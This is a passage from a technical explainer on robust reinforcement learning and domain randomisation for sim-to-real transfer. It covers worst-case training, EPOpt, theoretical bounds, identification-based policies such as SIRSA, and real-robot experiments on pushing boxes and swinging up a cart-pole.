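| Chi-squared | $\sum_{s'} (P(s') - P^o(s'))^2 / P^o(s')$ | 0.111 |
| Kullback–Leibler | $\sum_{s'} P(s') \ln (P(s')/P^o(s'))$ | 0.044 |
| Wasserstein | least total of (probability moved × distance moved) | 0.1 × distance between the two states |

With total variation and a radius of 0.1, the worst case moves 0.1 of the probability from the best next state to the worst. If the upright state is worth 50 points and the fallen state nothing, the value drops from 45 to 40. The worst distribution is less obvious for the other measures, but the search is still manageable. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) gives formulas for total variation, chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler balls that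 replace the search over distributions with a search over a single number.

A ball has the advantage that the learner needs data only from the nominal environment. Xu and colleagues assume a simulator that returns a next state for any requested state, action and step, and prove that with total variation

$$\frac{8H^5|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{32H^3|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{\epsilon\delta}$$

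samples are enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case return with probability at least $1-\delta$. $H$ is the number of steps, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Apart from logarithms, this is a factor of $H$ more than ordinary learning needs. It is still a large number: for 100 states, two actions, ten steps with at most one point each, an error of one point and 99 per cent confidence, the formula gives 3.2 billion. A learner that cannot restart the simulator at will has a further problem, which Ghosh and colleagues call the information deficit, because the worst-case environment may lead to states that the learner rarely visited in the nominal one.

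The radius of a ball is hard to relate to physical quantities. In a simulator without randomness, a pole of 0.50 and a pole of 0.51 each lead to a single next state, and the two states differ slightly. The total variation distance between these outcomes is 1, the maximum, however small the physical difference. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 around the 0.50 environment therefore excludes the pole of 0.51, yet it includes an environment in which every push has a 10 per cent chance of putting the cart in the worst possible state. Chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler balls exclude every next state that the nominal environment never produces, so here they contain only the nominal environment. Wasserstein distance accounts for how far the next state moves, so it suits small changes in physics better.

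### Three settings in training, three in testing

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) ran the clearest test of the finite list in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. They modified MPO, a learning algorithm that trains one network to estimate the value of actions and another to choose them. For each of nine simulated control tasks, they picked three values of one parameter for training and three others for testing.

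| Task | Parameter | Training values | Test values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, balancing | Pole length (m) | 0.5, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 |
| Cart and pole, swing-up | Pole length (m) | 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 |
| Pendulum, swing-up | Ball mass (kg) | 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 |
| Acrobot (double pendulum) | First pole length (m) | 1.0, 1.025, 1.05 | 1.15, 1.2, 1.25 |
| Cheetah, running | Torso length (m) | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.325, 0.35 |
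| Hopper, hopping | Calf length (m) | 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 |
| Hopper, standing | Calf length (m) | 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.4, 0.475, 0.5 |
| Walker, walking and running (two tasks) | Thigh length (m) | 0.225, 0.2375, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.4 |

All the agents acted only in the nominal environment, which had the smallest training value, but they learned from each step differently. The ordinary agent used the nominal simulator's next state. For the robust agent, all three simulators computed a next state from the same state and action, and the agent learned from the lowest of the three states' estimated values. The "soft-robust" agent learned from their average. The robust agent's worst case was rectangular, since the pole could be 0.5 metres long in one update and 2.1 metres in the next.

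Each training run lasted 30,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated it five times. The robust agent had a higher average reward than the ordinary one on the test settings of all nine tasks. The soft-robust agent beat the ordinary one on every task except the cheetah, but it never beat the robust one. On the walking task, the robust agent dragged one leg, while the ordinary agent learned a regular gait. The robust method also did better when a simulated robot hand had to turn a cube, especially with the smaller cubes.

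Of the 27 test values in the nine tasks, 24 lie outside the training range. The guarantee that motivates worst-case training applies only within that range, so the experiment provides little evidence about it. The results are mostly evidence that this kind of training also helped somewhat outside the range.

Part of the advantage came from the choice of nominal environment. In most tasks the test values lie beyond the largest training value and far from the nominal one, and the robust agent had also trained on simulators closer to the test values. When Mankowitz and colleagues made the middle or largest pole length nominal for the balancing task, all three agents did about equally well. For the pendulum, the robust agent still did much better with the middle value as nominal. This explanation fits the cheetah less well, because its test values lie on the nominal side of the range and the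 robust agent still did better.

Training the ordinary agent for three times as many episodes on the balancing and pendulum tasks did not remove the difference. The agent did not improve, and sometimes it got worse. On the same two tasks, the robust agent also did significantly better than domain randomisation with the three training settings. Domain randomisation improved on the pendulum when it used 100 settings, but it still did not overtake the robust agent, which used three. Both comparisons used a single learning algorithm, so they do not show that three well-chosen settings generally beat a hundred random ones.

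Domain randomisation and the soft-robust agent average at different points in the calculation. Domain randomisation collects steps from each environment and averages the errors in the value estimates. The soft-robust agent takes one state and action, averages the values of the next states from the three simulators, and then computes a single error.

A further test used eight pole lengths from 0.5 to 1.9 metres and six pendulum settings from 1.0 to 1.5. The pole lengths were all inside the training range, but most were in the wide gap between the two shortest training poles. The soft-robust agent did better than the robust one near the nominal setting, but its performance fell as the settings moved further away. In the nominal environment, both were competitive with the ordinary agent.

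The researchers then replaced the longest training pole in the balancing task with one of 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 metres and again tested at 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 metres. The robust agent was close to optimal when the replacement was near the test lengths. With the 3.5-metre pole its performance dropped, even though all the test lengths were inside the training range. It still did significantly better than the ordinary agent. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, the drop was probably because the agent had become robust to a pole much longer than those it was tested on. Adding a training environment can therefore make the policy worse in others.

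### Between the average and the worst case

One extreme environment can determine the whole outcome of worst-case training. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) reduces this effect by training on the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of environments drawn from a probability distribution over environment parameters. It maximises the mean return over that fraction, a quantity known in finance as *conditional value at risk*. This quantity is the ordinary average when $\epsilon = 1$ and approaches the worst case as $\epsilon$ approaches zero.

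The three policies from the invented table of returns earlier show what happens in between. With the three pole lengths equally likely, policy B, which had the best worst case, scores highest for every $\epsilon$ below two-thirds. Policy C scores highest from there to about 0.89, and policy A, which had the best average, scores highest above that. At $\epsilon = 0.8$, policy C's returns at its two weakest lengths count in full and its return at the strongest counts in part, which gives 70.4, compared with 68.8 for A and 67.9 for B.

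In each round, the algorithm draws 240 sets of parameters, runs the current policy once in each of the resulting environments, and ranks the runs by return. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it keeps only the worst 24 runs and adjusts the policy to improve on those. Training on bad runs from the start makes learning unstable, because the policy has not yet found any good behaviour to build on. When comparing different values of $\epsilon$, Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all the runs for the first 100 rounds and the worst fraction for the next 100. On a simulated hopping robot, smaller fractions made returns more consistent but slightly lowered the average.

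EPOpt ranks single runs, so a run may fall in the worst tenth because the environment is hard or because the starting position was unlucky. It weights environments by their probability, so a very hard but very improbable environment has only a limited effect on the policy. EPOpt also keeps the environment's parameters constant during each run, so it never trains on a pole whose length changes partway through.

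### A fixed environment that the policy cannot see

Newer work also keeps the environment fixed and computes the worst case exactly. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) studies a finite set of environments that share the same actions and observations. One of them is the real environment, but the policy receives no label identifying it. The policy also can't see the full state, so it needs memory. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of tasks where the full state is hidden.

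In their introductory example, a robot on a grid has to reach an exit without hitting an obstacle. It cannot observe its own position, only whether the obstacle is in its current row, and the wind sometimes blows it south. The obstacle may be in any of three places, each of which defines a separate environment. A policy optimised for one environment hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the other two. The robust policy uses two memory states to work out where the obstacle is, and moves up at least twice to counter the wind. In all three environments, its expected penalty is equivalent to at most a 2 per cent chance of hitting the obstacle once.

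The algorithm that found this policy repeatedly computes which environment in the set gives the current policy its lowest return, then adjusts the policy slightly to do better in that environment. This can make another environment the worst one, so the worst-case return may not rise at every step, and the algorithm keeps the best policy found so far. Finding the best policy with unlimited memory is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can solve every case. Galesloot and colleagues therefore limit the policy's memory to a fixed number of states, and they do not guarantee finding the best policy even within that limit.

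Evaluating the policy separately in each environment would take too long for large sets. The algorithm instead uses structure that the environments share, and it has handled sets of more than 100,000 environments. In experiments on simulated tasks with discrete states, its policies outperformed those of several other methods, both in the worst case and in environments outside the training set. Galesloot writes in Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) that real deployment would require handling continuous quantities.

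### What worst-case training guarantees

If a policy's lowest return over the uncertainty set $U$ is $m$, then

$$J(\pi, e) \ge m \quad \text{for every } e \in U.$$

This follows from the definition of a minimum. It holds however rarely an environment occurs, so unlike the sampling bounds, it covers the cart with the 0.605 pole if that pole is in the set. But $J$ is an expected return, so a single run can fall below $m$. The policy may also be far from the best one for the actual environment, and the guarantee does not apply to environments outside the set.

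The lower limit is only as reliable as the calculation of $m$. Galesloot and colleagues compute $m$ exactly, so the limit is valid even if a better policy exists. Mankowitz and colleagues estimate values with a neural network. Their proof that the robust update converges assumes exact values, so it does not guarantee the returns of their trained agents. EPOpt maximises an average over sampled bad runs and gives no lower limit for any particular environment.

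The robust Bellman update on lengths 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 protects against each of those lengths and against an environment that picks one of them at random at every step, because an average of several values cannot be lower than the lowest of them. It does not protect against a pole of length 0.60, because that pole's next state is not a random mixture of the next states for the listed lengths. To cover every length in the range, the engineer has to minimise over the whole range or assume something about how returns change between the listed values.

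### Does the designer have to know the set in advance?

Critics can object that this guarantee assumes engineers know which conditions the system will meet, which is the hardest part of the problem. Engineers can prepare for the conditions they know about, so the dangerous ones are those that nobody listed. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car's braking system. They note that road surface, brightness, tyre pressure, load and wear can all change unpredictably, and they consider it infeasible to simulate every possible condition.

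Mankowitz and colleagues reply that choosing the set by hand is common practice and that practitioners often know their systems well. This is reasonable for pole length or load, whose limits an engineer can look up or measure. It is less convincing when applied to their own experiment, because the same people chose the training and test values.

Data can replace some of this knowledge. Mankowitz and colleagues also recorded data from simulated systems with different pole lengths or masses, as a factory might from several slightly different robots. They trained a transition model for each system and used these models as the uncertainty set. With as few as 100 data points per system, the models were too inaccurate and the policies did poorly. With more data, the policies did better than those trained on the true simulators, especially in the more distant test environments, but this advantage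 disappeared with up to a million points. The researchers suggest that slightly wrong models add useful variation around each predicted next state.

EPOpt can correct a poor initial guess about the parameters. After each trial in the target environment, it gives more weight to parameters that make the observed movements likely, then retrains on the revised distribution. On the hopping robot, EPOpt found a good policy after 11 trials, although the true parameters were far from the initial guess. It can correct only parameters that the simulator includes, and the early trials take place before the policy is ready for the real conditions.

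Curi and colleagues replace the list of environments with an adversary that can disturb the system at every step. Their algorithm learns a model of the system from experience and trains the policy against the disturbances that the model predicts will be worst. The designer must still specify what the adversary can do. The method also requires applying these disturbances to the real system during training, for example by changing the surface on which a car brakes.

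All these methods reduce how much the designer has to know about factors already identified, but none of them adds a factor that is missing from the simulator, the data and the adversary's options. Domain randomisation has the same problem, since it needs a range as well as probabilities within it. But the worst case is more sensitive to mistakes at the edge of the range. Adding an extreme environment with a probability of 1 per cent can change a policy's average return by at most 1 per cent of the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. The same addition can change which policy has the best worst case, as the 3.5-metre pole did.

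## Randomised simulators and policies that identify their environment in use

Worst-case training produces a single policy that must work in every environment in the uncertainty set. A policy that can identify its environment from experience could act more like one trained for that environment alone. Domain randomisation can produce such policies if they have memory.

### The training loop

Chen and colleagues describe the usual procedure. Engineers build a simulator and match it to the real machine as closely as they can. They choose a range for each parameter they are still unsure about, such as friction, mass or delay. In every training episode, they draw new values from these ranges, usually uniformly. They then install the trained policy on the real machine without further training, which researchers call *zero-shot transfer*.

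For the cart, the simulator might use a pole length of 0.31 in one episode and 0.68 in the next. The policy never receives these numbers. It is often a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state between steps and so can use what happened earlier in the episode.

### One hidden environment per episode

The mathematical model of this loop is a *latent Markov decision process*, which consists of a set $\mathcal{U}$ of environments and a probability distribution $\nu$ over them. Each episode takes place in a single environment drawn at random from $\nu$, and the policy does not observe which one. Domain randomisation maximises the average return over $\nu$, and the policy may now use the whole history of the episode. The model is a special case of the partially observable process described earlier, in which the hidden part of the state is the identity of the environment.

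In an ordinary Markov decision process, an optimal policy needs only the present state, but in the latent version earlier steps carry extra information. Suppose half of all carts have a motor wired in reverse. An episode has 200 separate pushes. Each starts with the cart at rest in the centre of the track and earns a point if the cart moves to the right. The state is the same before every push, so a policy without memory must choose between left and right with the same probabilities each time. Whatever those probabilities are, it averages 100 points over the two kinds of cart. A policy with memory can choose the first push at random and use the cart's movement to get every later push right, for an average of 199.5 points.

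Most differences between environments take longer to detect. After $t$ steps, the probability that the hidden environment is $e$ is

$$b_t(e) \;\propto\; \nu(e) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P_e(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i),$$

where $P_e(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)$ is the probability, in environment $e$, of the state that followed action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. Suppose two pole lengths are equally likely at the start, and each observed movement is three times as probable with the short pole as with the long one. The probability of the short pole rises to 75 per cent after one step, 90 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three. Nobody programs this calculation into a recurrent network. Training strengthens any use of the history that raises the average return, and telling the poles apart usually does.

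### How far the policy can fall short

Chen and colleagues proved limits on the sim-to-real gap of idealised domain randomisation. They assume that training finds the optimal policy for the latent process with uniform $\nu$, and that the real environment is in $\mathcal{U}$. An episode has $H$ steps, and the gap never exceeds $H$. They also assume that in every environment, for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second within $D$ steps on average, where $D$ is called the *diameter*.

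Take first a set of $M$ environments that are all clearly different. For any two of them, there is a state and an action for which the probabilities of the next state differ by at least $\delta$, adding up the absolute differences. The gap is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{D M^3 \log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4},$$

where $S$ is the number of states. "Of the order of" means up to a constant factor that the theorem leaves open. The number of steps appears only inside logarithms, so the bound hardly grows as episodes get longer. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* tightens the result by removing $H$ from the squared logarithm. The bound is far more sensitive to the other quantities. Doubling the number of environments multiplies it by at least 8, and halving $\delta$ multiplies it by at least 16.

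The proof starts with an explicit policy that goes to the states and actions where the environments differ, rules out environments until one remains, and then follows the best policy for that one. Suppose its return falls short of the optimum by at most $C$ in every environment. The policy that domain randomisation finds may work quite differently, but it has the best average return, so its average shortfall is also at most $C$. Its shortfalls over all $M$ environments therefore add up to at most $MC$. Since none of them can be negative, the shortfall in the real environment, which is one of the $M$, is at most $MC$.

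If some environments are nearly alike, the policy may never find out which one it is in. The bound for any finite set of $M$ environments is of the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}.$$

The total loss can now grow with the length of the episode, but less than proportionally. Lengthening an episode from 200 to 20,000 steps multiplies the bound on total loss by a little over 10, so the bound on loss per step falls to roughly a tenth of its earlier value. The policy can confuse two environments for a long time only if they behave similarly, which also limits how much it loses by confusing them.

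Chen and colleagues show that for every policy there is a set of $M$ environments, and a choice of the real one, for which the gap is at least of the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$, so no policy can do better than $\sqrt{H}$ in general. This holds for sufficiently large problems, with at least 100 environments and ten actions. The upper and lower limits grow with $H$ at the same rate, but the upper one is larger by a factor of about $M\sqrt{D}$. It is therefore still unknown how much each additional environment widens the gap in the worst case.

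The diameter assumption rules out mistakes that cannot be undone. It fails for the ordinary balancing task, where a fallen pole ends the episode, but is more plausible for a cart that can swing its pole back up. Without the assumption, the gap can be of order $H$, the worst possible, because a policy that identifies its environment by trial and error may make an irreversible mistake first.

### Continuous ranges

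Engineers usually randomise over continuous ranges, so $\mathcal{U}$ is infinite and the chance of drawing exactly the real environment is zero. The theory then needs returns to vary smoothly near the real environment. Let $\mathcal{C}_\epsilon$ be the set of simulated environments within a distance $\epsilon$ of the real one, and let $L$ limit how fast the policy's return can change with distance inside that set. The gap is at most of the order of

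$$\frac{D\sqrt{d_e H \log(H \cdot \mathcal{N})}}{\nu(\mathcal{C}_\epsilon)} + L\epsilon.$$

The numbers $d_e$ and $\mathcal{N}$ measure how varied the simulated environments are, and $\nu(\mathcal{C}_\epsilon)$ is the probability that a random draw lands near the real environment. The division by this probability comes from the same averaging argument as before. If one draw in a hundred lands near the real environment, a policy could fall $100C$ short there and still fall only $C$ short on average.

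Suppose an engineer doubles the width of ten ranges to be safe. The volume of the sampled region grows by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and the probability of sampling an environment near the real one shrinks by the same factor. The first term of the bound therefore becomes 1,024 times as large, even if $d_e$ and $\mathcal{N}$ stay the same.

This describes an upper bound, and nobody has measured a loss of that size. The bound covers the case where the policy's whole shortfall is concentrated around the real environment. If the shortfall were spread evenly, the policy would lose no more than $C$ there. The bound can also be too weak to use. If the neighbourhood covers a tenth of each of ten ranges, $\nu(\mathcal{C}_\epsilon)$ is $10^{-10}$. Ignoring the other factors, an episode would then need more than $10^{20}$ steps before the first term dropped below $H$, the gap of the worst possible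 policy.

### The real environment has to be in the simulated class

All these guarantees assume that some setting of the simulator reproduces the real environment, and in the finite case the match must be exact. A policy with memory can then identify the real environment as one it was trained in. If the real track has friction and no simulated track does, the history of the episode matches none of the training environments. The network will still produce actions, perhaps treating the cart as one with a heavier load, but the theorems no longer bound the loss.

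*Statistical Guarantees* proves a weaker result for environments that are similar but not identical. If rewards are between 0 and 1 per step and the next-state probabilities in two environments never differ by more than $\Delta$ in total variation distance, any policy's returns in the two differ by at most $H^2\Delta$. For an episode of 200 steps, this bound is informative only if $\Delta$ is below 0.005. In a simulator without randomness, the distance between two slightly different poles is 1, as we saw for uncertainty balls, so the bound is uninformative.

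### Too few training environments

Domain randomisation deliberately hides the environment's parameters from the policy. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that a shortage of training environments can have a similar effect even when the policy observes everything relevant. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that always shows the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to use the map. But it may misread the map in a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95 per cent of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

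They then ran a version of this problem with pictures of clothing. The policy sees one picture and has to name the item. If it answers wrongly, it loses a point and has to guess again. DQN, a standard learning algorithm, learned to give a fixed answer to each picture. This is optimal for the training pictures, whose labels it has learned, but if its first answer to a new picture is wrong, it repeats that answer until the episode ends. Two simple variants did better on new pictures and equally well in training. One guessed at random after a first error, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely.

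For example, suppose the evidence gives three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an episode allows 20 guesses. Always guessing the most likely label makes 8 errors on average, while trying the labels in order of probability makes 0.5. A policy without memory cannot remember its failed guesses, but it can choose at random. The best random policy guesses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the label's probability given the evidence, and makes about 1.7 errors on average.

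Ghosh and colleagues model the general problem as an *epistemic POMDP*, where "epistemic" refers to uncertainty from lack of knowledge. The model has a prior probability distribution over possible worlds, each of which specifies what would happen in every environment, observed or not. The training data rule out some worlds and make others less likely. Each episode then takes place in a world drawn from those that remain, and the policy is not told which. For the cart, two worlds might behave identically with poles of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 but differently with a pole of 0.60. If the real world is drawn from the prior, a policy's expected return in this process equals its expected return in use.

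The best policy for the process usually needs memory, and the best policy without memory may have to act at random. The right action can even be one that is not optimal in any possible world. Looking through the windows in the zookeeper example is such an action. In each world, some reading of the map leads straight to the otters, but the robot does not know which reading is correct.

These conclusions depend on the prior, and nobody can confidently write one down for images or complex physics. The same paper's practical method, LEEP, approximates the remaining worlds by drawing random samples, with replacement, from the training levels. It trains one policy on each sample, penalises the policies for differing from their combination, and deploys the combination. In tests on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each, LEEP with four policies had higher returns on new levels than the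 standard algorithm PPO in three games and equalled it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO got worse on new levels during training and finished below where it started, while LEEP did not. LEEP's combined policy has no memory, so these gains come from hedging between actions and don't show whether a policy can identify its environment during an episode.

### Identifying what can be identified

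RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, trains a recurrent network on many environments and keeps its internal state from one episode to the next while the environment stays the same. The network also receives its previous action and reward. After training, its weights are fixed and it adapts only through its internal state. Because it is trained to maximise total reward over several episodes, it can learn to give up some reward in the first episode to gather information that increases its reward later.

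A single episode may not provide enough information to identify the environment. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that has to insert a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box accepts only small pegs, and the farther one accepts every size. A few movements reveal how strongly the arm responds to commands, but only trying to insert the peg reveals its size. An identification method that settles on a best guess may therefore pick the wrong box, while a purely cautious method makes no use of what the first movements revealed.

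Their method, SIRSA, combines the two. During training, several networks learn to predict the environment's parameters from recent states, actions and rewards, using the true values from the simulator. In use, the average of their predictions gives the centre of an uncertainty set, and the spread gives its width. The policy takes this set as an input and is trained to maximise the average return over the worst fraction of environments inside it, the same quantity that EPOpt uses. The set narrows only for parameters that can be inferred from the recent history.

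Two simplified tasks, in which a point has to travel around an obstacle, show when caution helps more and when identification does. In the first, the unknown parameter was the obstacle's size, which the point can learn only by touching the obstacle. A cautious method without identification had a worst-case score of 39.4, compared with 37.7 for an identification method. In the second, the unknown was the point's speed, which a single step reveals, and the identification method scored higher, at 37.9 compared with 37.3.

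On four larger simulated tasks, Xie and colleagues tested each policy on 20 new uncertainty sets, sampling 50 environments from each. The table gives the lowest return in each set, averaged over the sets and ten training runs.

| Task | Identification only | Caution only | Both (SIRSA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving around an obstacle | 37.6 | 37.1 | **37.9** |
| Minitaur (four-legged robot) | 174.0 | 183.1 | **187.8** |
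| Half-cheetah (running) | 3,774 | 3,806 | **4,146** |
| Peg insertion | 73.7 | 70.6 | **83.4** |

SIRSA leads in every row, although the differences on the first two tasks are within the noise. On peg insertion, which was designed to need both abilities, it leads by about 10 points, with standard errors of about 4 on each score, and also has the best average return. When the starting uncertainty set did not contain the true parameters, SIRSA and the identification method lost performance more slowly than the cautious methods, because their estimates could move outside that set. All the tests were in simulation, and the prediction networks can learn only about parameters that the simulator varies and labels.

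### Fitting the sampling distribution to real data

A policy can also start from a better guess. *Offline domain randomisation* uses recordings from the real machine to choose the sampling distribution before training begins. The engineer collects transitions, each consisting of a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$ and the next state $s'_i$, and looks for the normal distribution of simulator parameters $\xi$ that makes them most likely:

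$$\max_{\mu, \Sigma} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)}\,[\,P_\xi(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)\,].$$

The mean $\mu$ is the best guess for the parameters, the covariance $\Sigma$ describes how widely to vary them, and $N$ is the number of transitions. The engineer then runs the ordinary training loop with this distribution. *Statistical Guarantees* reports that policies trained with DROPO, a 2023 method of this kind, transferred better on standard benchmarks than policies trained with uniform ranges or two other fitting methods.

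The paper proves that the estimate is *consistent*, meaning that as the number of recorded transitions grows, the mean approaches the real parameters and the covariance approaches zero. The main conditions are that some setting of the simulator matches the real machine and that the recordings contain enough information to single out that setting. With an additional smoothness condition, the convergence happens with probability one.

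This addresses the weak point of the bound for continuous ranges, which is that the divisor $\nu(\mathcal{C}_\epsilon)$ can be tiny. With ten wide uniform ranges, it could be $10^{-10}$. The paper shows that the fitted distribution must eventually put more than half its probability near the real environment. The divisor is then above one-half and, by the averaging argument, the shortfall is at most $2C + L\epsilon$.

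The theorems do not give the number of transitions needed for a given sim-to-real gap. The recordings also have to show the relevant behaviour. A recording of a stationary cart with its pole hanging straight down, however long, gives no evidence about the pole's length. In such cases the estimate approaches a set of distributions that fit the data equally well, some of which may be far from the truth. If no setting matches the real machine, the estimate approaches whatever fits the recordings best.

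A narrow distribution also reduces the protection that randomisation was meant to provide. Recordings of a robot with an empty gripper may give a very precise estimate of its mass, but training a policy on masses near that estimate does little to prepare it for a full gripper.

### Results on real machines

The best-known early success is a robot hand that OpenAI trained in 2018 to turn objects with its fingers. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI trained it entirely in simulation. The engineers varied the object's appearance and physical parameters, including surface friction and joint damping. The policy was a recurrent network that could adapt to its environment. This single success showed that the approach could work on a difficult task, but not how much each part of the method contributed.

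Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, compared policies with and without information about the environment. A Franka robot arm had to push a box to within 3 centimetres of a target. They trained the policies in simulation on 400 combinations of the box's mass and two friction coefficients. One policy received only the current state. The others also received a *context*, a short list of numbers that a second network computed from recent movements. They trained this network either to estimate the true parameters, to help predict the next state, or to improve the policy's own objective. They then repeated the experiment with boxes whose centre of mass also varied.

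On the real robot, they tested each policy five times on each of 12 combinations of surface and box, and repeated the training three times. The table gives average success rates.

| Policy | Centre of mass fixed: simulation | Real robot | Centre of mass varied: simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 93% | 69% | 68% | 32% |
| Context estimates the parameters | 97% | 71% | 67% | 33% |
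| Context helps predict the next state | 99% | **78%** | 78% | **48%** |
| Context improves the policy's objective | 97% | **78%** | 59% | 31% |
| True parameters supplied | 97% | not possible | 95% | not possible |

Information about the environment helped, but only one way of obtaining it clearly helped in both experiments. Estimating the parameters directly made almost no difference on the real robot. The policy-objective method's average with a varied centre of mass is low partly because one training run failed even in simulation.

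The bottom row shows two separate sources of failure. With a varied centre of mass, supplying the true parameters gave 95 per cent success in simulation, compared with 78 per cent for the best learned context, so imperfect identification lowered success by about 17 points. That policy's success rate fell another 30 points on the real robot. Even with a fixed centre of mass, the same method's success rate fell 21 points on the robot, from 99 per cent in simulation. The real boxes had masses well inside the training range, but the friction of real surfaces is hard to measure and may have been outside it. The simulator may also have left out something that mattered. Both possibilities cast doubt on the assumption that the real environment belongs to the simulated class.

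The policy without context had no memory, so the experiment does not compare an explicit context with an ordinary recurrent network. Iannotta and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. In a separate pendulum simulation, using 30 past movements for the estimate usually worked slightly worse than using 10, probably because the policy had to act for longer before it had all 30.

Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained two policies for the cart and pole and transferred both to a laboratory cart. The balancing policy needed no randomisation. Trained in a single, carefully measured simulated environment, it recovered on the real cart from taps that tilted the pole by up to about 14 degrees.

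Swinging the pole up was much harder. The first policy, also trained without randomisation, switched the motor so violently between its extreme voltages that it broke a plastic wheel within about two seconds. Xu and Tran then added a filter to smooth the motor commands and tried several training schemes. The only one that worked on the real cart varied three properties of the motor by up to 5 per cent, increasing the variation gradually over the first 100 episodes. The resulting system typically took 15 to 40 seconds to get the pole from hanging to balanced. Policies trained with no randomisation failed, as did those trained with either four parameters or all physical parameters varied by 10 per cent. One of these policies kept the pole swinging for 200 seconds without getting it upright.

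These results are not enough to conclude that 5 per cent is the right amount, because the successful scheme differed from the others in several ways and each scheme produced only one controller. The swing-up policies also had no memory beyond the smoothing filter, and a policy with memory might have coped with the wider ranges. Chen and colleagues' guarantees do not apply to the swing-up policies, both because of this limited memory and because the guarantees assume a finite number of possible actions, whereas a motor voltage can take any value.

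Rewards in simulation poorly predicted which policy would work on the real cart. Several policies that later failed on the cart had brought the pole upright in all 100 undisturbed simulated runs. In a harsher simulated test, with strong noise in the measurements and motor commands, the policy that worked on the real cart succeeded in all 100 runs, and none of the others succeeded in more than 88.

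## What covering a wider range costs

The laboratory cart learned to swing up its pole when trained with small variations in its motor, but failed when trained with wider ones. Widening the range can cause four different problems: the policy may do worse in ordinary conditions, training may need more data, training may need more computation, or training may fail because the range includes impossible or contradictory cases. Engineers often explain such results by calling the wide range "too conservative", which doesn't distinguish among these problems.

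### A measure for each cost

*Nominal loss* is the regret in the nominal environment $e_0$, $J^*(e_0) - J(\pi, e_0)$. In the invented table of three policies, with the 0.50 pole as nominal, this loss is 0 points for policy A, 25 for B and 10 for C. More data may not reduce it, because the best policy for the whole range may differ from the best one for $e_0$.

*Sample cost* is the number of samples a method needs to get within $\epsilon$ of the best possible value of its own objective. Two methods with different objectives may therefore need different amounts of data to reach different policies.

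*Computational cost* is the number of operations needed once the data are available, and how fast that number grows with problem size. The grid of $10^{10}$ simulator runs described earlier is an example.

*Incompatibility* is the smallest maximum regret that any single policy can achieve over a set of environments. It is large when every environment is solvable but the solutions conflict. An impossible environment instead has a low $J^*(e)$. Adding environments to the set can raise its incompatibility but never lower it.

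### Three ways to use an estimated model

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compare sample costs for systems of the form

$$X_{t+1} = A X_t + B U_t + W_t,$$

where $X_t$ is the state, $U_t$ the control signal and $W_t$ random noise. The controller is a matrix $K$ that sets $U_t = K X_t$, and its cost is the long-run average of weighted squares of the state and the control signal. A cart and pole behaves roughly like this while the pole is nearly upright.

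The engineer does not know $A$ and $B$, and estimates their entries with a least-squares fit to data from $N$ experiments with random control signals. The fit also gives an ellipsoid around the estimate that probably contains the true values. *Certainty equivalence* designs the best controller for the estimate as if it were correct. Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over a uniform distribution on the ellipsoid. Robust control here minimises the largest regret in the ellipsoid, not the highest cost.

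The measure of success is the excess cost, the amount by which a controller's cost in the true system exceeds the lowest possible. Leaving out constant factors and terms that shrink faster, the upper bounds are

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\,\mathrm{FI}^{-1})}{N} \;\text{ (certainty equivalence, domain randomisation)}, \qquad \frac{d\,\lVert H\,\mathrm{FI}^{-1}\rVert}{N} \;\text{ (robust control)}.$$

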